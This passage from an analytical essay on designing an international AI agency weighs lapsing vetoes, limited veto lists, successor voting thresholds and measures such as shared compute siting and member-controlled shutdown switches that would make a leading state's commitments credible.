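Each holder's share shrinks gradually, but it still has a full veto in year three and loses it in year four, when its share falls below a third. The two also lose their power to run the agency together that year, because their combined share falls below two-thirds. After that, their blocking power declines gradually, since a holder needs more allies each year to block a decision. The two can still block together in year ten. A holder could also try to raise the required majority as its share fell, and a higher threshold preserved the American veto at the IMF.

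*A veto limited to listed decisions* would give a holder less to lose when it lapsed, or could replace the lapse. In the earlier calculation, a permanent right to refuse inspections of certain military sites might be worth enough to keep the holder in the agency in year ten, when it could get 42 points elsewhere. But the holders would want the most important decisions on the list. Intelsat's list of fourteen decisions covered most of what mattered. A list that named particular types of AI would also be easy to get round. When OpenAI restricted research on its Astra models in August 2026, their use of computing power fell by 59.2 percent in a week, but work on other models offset about 85 percent of the fall.

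*A successor voting rule written at the start*, such as a requirement of 20 votes, would spare the members a negotiation in year ten, when a holder might be at its strongest. But they would have to choose the rule when they knew least about the world in which it would operate, which is Forethought's reason for postponing the final design. The holders would bargain hard over the rule, and might accept the end of their formal vetoes only if the threshold let them block decisions easily with friends. In the example, a threshold of 20 votes out of 30 would already let the United States do so with its ten friends. With a threshold of 19, it would also need one independent member.

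None of these clauses changes how strong a holder will be in year ten. Fearon notes that a rising state may have reason to limit the sources of its new strength, because doing so eases the weaker side's fears and makes a preventive attack less likely. In an AI agency, a holder could put much of its computing capacity in other members' territory, or accept shutdown switches that they control, as Forethought proposes for its own project. The holder would then gain less by leaving, so its promise would be easier to believe at signing. These measures would have to cover the large data centres that American and Chinese companies build at home, and governments that foresee a race may be least willing to give up control of them.
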